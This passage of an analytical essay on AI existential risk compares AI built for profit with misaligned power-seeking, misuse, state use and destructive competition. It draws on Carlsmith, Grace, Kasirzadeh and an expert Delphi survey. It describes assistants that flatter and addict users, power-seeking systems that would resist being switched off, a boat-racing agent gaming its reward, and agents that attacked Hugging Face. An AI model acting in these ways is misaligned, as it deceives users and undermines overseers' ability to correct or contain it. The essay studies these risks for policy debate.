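The critique develops this into a scenario that its author found more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller ones adapt their models for particular customers. The AI does not seek power, but it is not fully truthful. Sellers make it subtly addictive and flattering, and spend less on truthfulness because customers care less about it. People increasingly treat warnings as attacks on their status and ignore careful studies of their assistants' faults. Those who distrust the technology start fewer AI companies, and their share of wealth and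 influence shrinks.

This version depends more on the profit motive than Kulveit's original argument does, because commercial selection produces the assistants that keep people from noticing their loss. Premises 1 to 3 would then help bring about premise 6. The experiments on flattery support the starting point, since participants preferred the AI that told them they were right, but do not show that a whole society would keep preferring it as the damage mounted. The scenario also assumes that buyers of truthful AI remain a minority, even though investors, armies and insurers lose money or battles when they believe false things.

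### If corporations have not ruined the world

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) raises an objection to arguments of this kind. The usual argument is that superhuman AI systems will be disastrous because they will pursue goals that differ from ours and be powerful enough to take control of the future. Grace applies the same reasoning to corporations, which also pursue goals that do not match humanity's and can do far more than any individual. This reasoning implies that corporations will ruin the future, but few people think they will, so she concludes that the argument proves too much.

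Grace's objection is aimed at AI that pursues its own goals, but it applies at least as strongly to AI built for profit. Companies have optimised for commercial success for centuries, and some of their products have harmed people, changed people's habits, reached billions and gone uncorrected for decades. If that were enough for a permanent loss of control, it should have happened already. Grace imagines a future that fits the moderate conclusion but not the strong one, in which AI systems try to maximise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. Everyone buys enormous amounts from Amazon and people often wonder if it is too much, but killing everyone never looks like a good strategy.

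Grace anticipates three replies: the people who make up corporations can restrain them, corporations are not clever enough to take over, and corporations are not coherent enough to do so. She answers that the case for AI risk must then include whichever of these differences it relies on, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

Corporations consist of people, and this is the difference that matters most for premise 6. A harmful plan needs staff to carry it out, and any of them may refuse, resign or call a journalist. If a plan needs 200 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 13 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, that chance rises to 95 per cent. Automation also removes a company's need for a society that can raise, feed and educate its future staff.

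People inside a company are an imperfect safeguard, however. Studies published in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and American tobacco companies publicly disputed the link for decades while thousands of employees kept working for them. The US Surgeon General declared smoking a cause of lung cancer in 1964, but Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009.

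Society corrected much of the harm in those 45 years. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, roughly half that share did by 2009, and fewer than 12 per cent do now. Warnings, taxes, lawsuits and bans on smoking indoors all helped before a regulator had full powers. Tobacco still kills more than 7 million people a year worldwide. The precedent strongly supports premise 4, but it counts against premise 6, because the American smoking rate fell by more than two thirds even though cigarettes are addictive and had rich defenders.

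Oil is a closer comparison than tobacco for premise 6, because smokers can live without cigarettes but a modern city cannot suddenly do without fuel. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy. Critch and Russell suggest that an unchecked AI industry could resist regulation as oil and tobacco companies have, but much faster, because AI can think and act faster than people.

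Oil also shows that people can depend on a product without depending on its most harmful feature. Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and it poisoned people for most of a century. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021, and people could still drive. Similarly, a society that could not give up AI might still be able to ban assistants that flatter their users or plead with them to stay. Premise 6 is much weaker for harms caused by such features than for harms caused by replacing people with AI.

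Governments are a more worrying comparison for AI systems than companies are. They can tax, break up or close a corporation, which is one reason corporations have not done more harm. Where no state restrained it, a company could take over a society. The East India Company began as a trading firm and ruled much of India for about a century, with an army that at its height was larger than Britain's. Its rule ended in 1858, after a large rebellion, when the British government took its place, but most Indians had no more say under the new ruler.

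Governments' goals can differ sharply from their citizens' interests, and some governments have caused famines that killed millions. Most such regimes eventually changed or fell, often when officials and soldiers stopped obeying. The 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not attack the crowds. An AI force would obey unless somebody had designed it to refuse, so replacing soldiers and police with AI may matter more for premise 6 than replacing office workers.

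Grace's comparison refutes any claim that great power and badly matched goals are enough to ruin the world. Those who expect permanent harm must therefore explain what AI changes, and their best answer is that companies and states would stop needing people. History offers little evidence for or against this, because every company and government so far has needed people. The need could fade at different speeds in different places. Observers could track it by measuring how much of a state's revenue comes from taxes on wages, how many people must agree before the state can use force, and how long a hospital or power grid could run with its AI switched off.

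## How this argument differs from other accounts of AI risk

Many people who expect serious harm from AI do not see profit as the main cause. Some fear systems that seek power for themselves, or criminals and governments that use AI against other people. Others fear that competition will push people into choices that none of them want. These dangers can occur together, and one company may contribute to all of them. Separating them is still useful because a measure that removes one danger may have no effect on another or make it worse.

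### Four other accounts

Misaligned power-seeking means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and gains power to achieve them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks this fear into six claims about what will happen by 2070. Each claim assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. It will also make plans and understand what it could gain from having power.
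2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive enough to release.
4. Some released systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power.
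6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave the claims probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, in that order, which multiply to about 5 per cent. He called the estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

An AI might seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems and which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Sceptics reply that real systems will get their goals from human choices and training data, so what is true of most possible goals may not be true of theirs.

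Carlsmith's second claim involves commercial pressure, because powerful systems would be worth a lot of money. One objection is that a catastrophe would be terrible for business, so even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to prevent one. Bales and his co-authors consider this objection reasonable in principle, but they reply that a company might not see the problem in time, because a system could behave well during development and become dangerous after release. The objection has much less force against the argument about AI built for profit, because the harms in that argument can be good for business, as when a feed keeps a student awake.

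Both fears can start with a badly chosen proxy. Bales and colleagues describe a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game. The system was rewarded for points, so it steered in circles to collect them instead of winning the race. Its designers had good reason to change the reward, but a company that makes money from a proxy has less reason to change it.

Deliberate misuse is a simpler danger because a person intends the harm. According to AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, AI could speed up the development of dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites a drug-discovery company's research on whether software built to find medicines could help design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX. AI Impacts also gives the counterarguments that people may develop a terrible weapon and never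 use it, and that weapons that could cause extinction may not be feasible soon.

States can use AI to watch opponents, spread propaganda and replace officials or soldiers who might refuse an order. Some democratic governments have already misused surveillance technology. Kasirzadeh cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the Polish government's use of Pegasus spyware against civil society groups. AI Impacts raises the more general fear that people who agree today on what is good might, with far more power, choose futures that others would consider catastrophic. An obvious objection is that this applies to anything that makes people more powerful.

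Competition can be destructive even when no one involved intends harm. If only the most ruthless strategy survives, everyone may have to adopt it. In a tense enough situation, even well-meaning governments may have no better option than a dangerous one, as with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. AI Impacts points out that AI will affect many competitive situations, and that nobody knows whether it will make most of them better or worse.

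| Account | Whose aims cause the harm | Must the AI disobey its operator? | How capable it must be | How fast harm arrives | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI built for profit | A company's | No | Today's feeds and chatbots are enough for some harm | Over years, often unnoticed | Change what companies can earn money from, through liability, rules and better measures |
| Misaligned power-seeking | The AI's own | Yes | Better than the best humans at tasks that bring power | Possibly suddenly, after a period of good behaviour | Research on alignment, and limits on what developers may build and release |
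| Deliberate misuse | A criminal's or terrorist's | No | Able to give expert help with a weapon or cyberattack | Within hours or months of a decision to attack | Restricted access, models that refuse, and stronger defences |
| Use by states to gain or keep power | A ruler's | No | Today's systems can help with surveillance, but replacing an army would take far more | Over years, or overnight in a coup | Courts, elections, a free press and divided control of AI |
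| Destructive competition | Each competitor's, though none wants the result | No | Simple trading programs are enough for a market crash | From minutes in a market to decades in an arms race | Agreements that outsiders can check, and rules that bind everyone |

Imagining an AI that obeys perfectly, a world with only one developer, or a builder that does not need a profit helps to show what drives each danger.

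### If the AI obeyed perfectly

A perfectly obedient system would accept correction and let people switch it off, so perfect obedience would end misaligned power-seeking but none of the other four dangers.

The video app already does what its owner wants. If its software followed instructions more exactly, the company could pursue viewing time more effectively, and the student might sleep even less. Obedience also makes AI more useful to dictators and terrorists, so one of the main protections against misuse is a chatbot that refuses its user. That chatbot is obeying the developer who told it to refuse, so "perfect obedience" means little without specifying whom the AI should obey.

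Competition can also do harm when every AI system obeys its user. Suppose every job seeker has an assistant that sends out 500 applications a week. The assistants all work as intended, but employers receive far more applications than they can read, and nobody's chances improve. An applicant who stopped using an assistant would fall behind the others.

### If there were only one developer

Competition pushes companies to copy whatever earns money, but it also lets unhappy users switch to a rival. A company with no rivals could afford to remove a profitable but harmful feature, since its customers would have nowhere else to go. For the same reason, it would have less need to please them. A lack of competition would therefore change the danger from AI built for profit without clearly reducing it.

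A single developer would have more time to check for misaligned power-seeking. In the model of a race between AI teams, a team without rivals would have no reason to skip precautions. A single developer could still misunderstand its own system, and if everyone used that system, one mistake would affect them all.

Misuse would probably become less likely with a single developer. If each developer has a 5 per cent chance a year of losing a dangerous model to thieves, the chance that at least one of ten independent developers loses a model in a given year is about 40 per cent. But a single developer may be the worst case for the use of AI by states, because a ruler who controlled it would face no opponent with a comparable system.

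Competition between developers would disappear by definition. Their customers would still compete with one another, as the job applicants do.

### If the builder did not need a profit

Suppose a charity took over the video app and funded it with donations. If its managers judged their success by viewing time, they could make the same mistake and keep the student awake. Public broadcasters worry about audience figures too. But once the managers learned about the harm, correcting it would reduce their viewing figures and not their income. Profit, the nearest thing to a cause in this account, therefore explains why a known harm continues better than it explains why the harm starts.

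In accounts of misaligned power-seeking, profit mainly speeds up development. Investors' money pays for larger systems, and companies hoping to reach the market first spend less time on testing. But a university or a ministry could misjudge a system's goals as easily as a company could, and a government that feared a rival country could also fund larger systems and rush their testing.

The role of profit in destructive competition depends on what the competitors want. Companies competing for customers mainly want profit, so the pursuit of profit helps cause any harm that follows. Governments in an arms race want security, and they would keep competing even if every AI company were a nonprofit.

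The risk of deliberate misuse depends little on whether an AI developer seeks profit. A charity that published a powerful model for anyone to download might help criminals more than a company that checked its customers' identities. A company has some reason to neglect such checks, because they cost money and turn buyers away, but misuse could also damage its reputation.

Profit is only a minor factor when states use AI to keep power. A private company sold the Pegasus spyware, so the profit motive helped governments obtain a tool they might have struggled to make themselves. But companies could not stop a state that built its own AI by refusing to sell to it.

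### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Kasirzadeh divides existential risks from AI by how the catastrophe comes about. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or irreversible decline. The standard example is a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips, which might kill people to stop them from switching it off or to use their bodies as material.

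In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

Suppose a country can recover from any shock of up to 100 units. AI-related problems such as fraud, unemployment and distrust lower that limit by 5 units a year, and repairs raise it by 2. After 20 years, the limit is 40. A shock of 50 units, which the country would once have survived, now ruins it. Faster repairs could have saved the country even if nobody had prevented the shock.

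Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Propaganda and fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and countries that no longer trust one another drift into war.

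One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent. Connections also let less damaged countries help the others. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative path is less plausible than the decisive one, but calls for simulations to test it. She also acknowledges that nobody yet has good methods for identifying the dangerous thresholds.

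The argument about AI built for profit only partly fits this scheme. Its moderate conclusion describes gradual harm that society can still correct, so the harm is not existential. In the strong conclusion, the damage is accumulative, and a lasting loss of welfare and agency could count as an unrecoverable decline. But the strong conclusion does not require a final shock, since people could lose the ability to change course while the economy and basic services keep working. Kasirzadeh's scenario also has several causes besides profit, including criminals and governments.

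Power-seeking does not have to be sudden either. Carlsmith puts less weight than some other writers on a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, and in his fifth claim the power-seeking of many systems can add up.

The distinction matters for policy. Kasirzadeh proposes centralised control for decisive risks, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies for accumulative risks. Each body would watch one sector and share what it finds, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. Inspectors who count computer chips might catch a secret attempt to build a superintelligence, but they wouldn't learn how flattering chatbots affect marriages.

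### How experts rank the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

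Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). For example, an expert who gave the levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points would produce an average severity of 3.15. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this for two futures, one in which companies and governments carry on as they are and one in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

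Assuming nothing changed, the experts gave competition between AI developers or states an average severity of 3.49, tied for highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power followed at 3.47. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 16.6 per cent for competition and 18.0 per cent for concentration of power. Assuming pragmatic efforts, their estimates fell to 7 and 11 per cent.

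The experts placed neither misalignment nor loss of human agency among the five most severe risks. They thought pragmatic efforts would lower the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by 8 percentage points, to 9 per cent. Both risks were also outside the top five in a separate question, where every expert could choose three main concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first in that question, chosen by 26.8 per cent of experts, and concentration of power came second with 23.5 per cent.

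The experts apparently expect competition to be easier to restrain than concentration of power. Competition started lower and fell more, so the difference cannot be explained by Saeri and colleagues' warning that higher risks may have fallen further because they had more room to fall. One expert called concentration of power perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk, since the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

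The exact order of the risks means little. The plausible ranges for the chance of catastrophe largely overlap for competition (12.0 to 21.6 per cent) and concentration of power (12.1 to 24.8 per cent). The participants were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and some had put themselves forward. People who choose to study a danger or answer a survey about it may be more worried than other experts. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do.

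The scale of harm measures some risks better than others. It covers ten areas, including deaths, financial losses, democratic norms and privacy, but has no separate area for people's ability to form their own views. A country full of people like the retired man, content and steered by their assistants, could score low in most of these areas. Five years is also a short time for gradual harm to appear. Saeri and his co-authors acknowledge that the experts may have found security disasters easier to picture than slow social change. They add that the levels may not match across areas, since permanent authoritarian rule and a loss of $100 billion both count as catastrophic.

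Another problem is that the 24 risks are not separate. Competition is a cause and loss of agency is a result, so it makes little sense to rank one above the other. Under business as usual, 18 of the risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Because the risks are probably linked, the researchers warn against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, which would put the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years at 85 per cent or more.

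Profit was not one of the 24 risks. The harms it might cause fall under several headings, including false information, concentration of power, loss of agency and overreliance on AI. Overreliance ranked eighth among the experts' main concerns but only twentieth for severity. The study is therefore poor evidence on whether AI built for profit matters more or less than misalignment, though better evidence that many specialists take competition and concentration of power at least as seriously as AI that pursues its own goals.

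### Which danger should come first

Researchers have argued for years about which of these dangers deserves the most attention. Kasirzadeh recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about existential risk, said in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that hers were not as "existentially serious". That year Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

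Critics of talk about extinction say it distracts from corporate power. Journalists, regulators and funders have limited time and money, and a company can look responsible by warning about a future superintelligence while it sells a harmful product now. Strict rules for machines that do not yet exist may cost such a company little. Rules that industry leaders ask for may even strengthen those leaders, as Lazar and his co-authors argue.

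There is some evidence against the claim about distraction. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that showed 10,800 people headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. California's laws on frontier AI and on companion chatbots also took effect in the same month, so legislators can deal with both. But the experiments tested ordinary readers, who can take on a new worry without dropping an old one. They do not cover the kind of distraction faced by a regulator with 50 inspectors, which has to take some of them off one job to start another.

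Others think that a focus on profit leads people to underestimate misalignment. Carlsmith grants that AI that does not seek power may do a lot of harm. But such a system will not try to keep its power when people decide to stop it, so he finds it much harder to see why they would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it became existential. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, he writes, but it is not trying to avoid being cleaned up. A government ministry could also lose control of an AI system, so someone who blamed everything on profit might wrongly conclude that AI would be safe in public hands. AI has already broken its limits, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though that incident does not prove that AI will seek lasting power.

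Carlsmith's point is a good objection to the strong conclusion but a weaker one to the moderate conclusion. People do not always notice harm, since users have given good ratings to conversations that apparently left them with false beliefs. A product's owner can also resist correction even if the product itself does not, though the history of tobacco suggests that owners can eventually lose.

Part of this disagreement is about values. Someone who gives full weight to all future generations may think a small chance of permanent ruin matters more than a near-certain harm that lasts ten years. Someone who distrusts estimates like Carlsmith's, or who cares most about people alive now, can reasonably think the opposite.

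A third group wants to treat the dangers together because they share causes. Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate social and existential risks strictly, since social risks can build up into existential ones. Saeri and his co-authors point to competition as one shared cause, because it penalises a developer for being careful when its rivals are not. The experts in their study judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough and recommends enforceable rules, such as liability, compulsory insurance and transparency requirements.

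Such rules could reduce several dangers at once, which is a good reason to begin with them. Other measures help with only one danger or involve a trade-off. A ban on advertising in chatbots would not stop a research model from escaping. Better methods of controlling AI would make an escape less likely, but would also give companies and governments a more exact tool. Outside evaluators protect people only from the dangers they test for. A team that checks whether a model can break out of its test environment will not find out whether it flatters its users.
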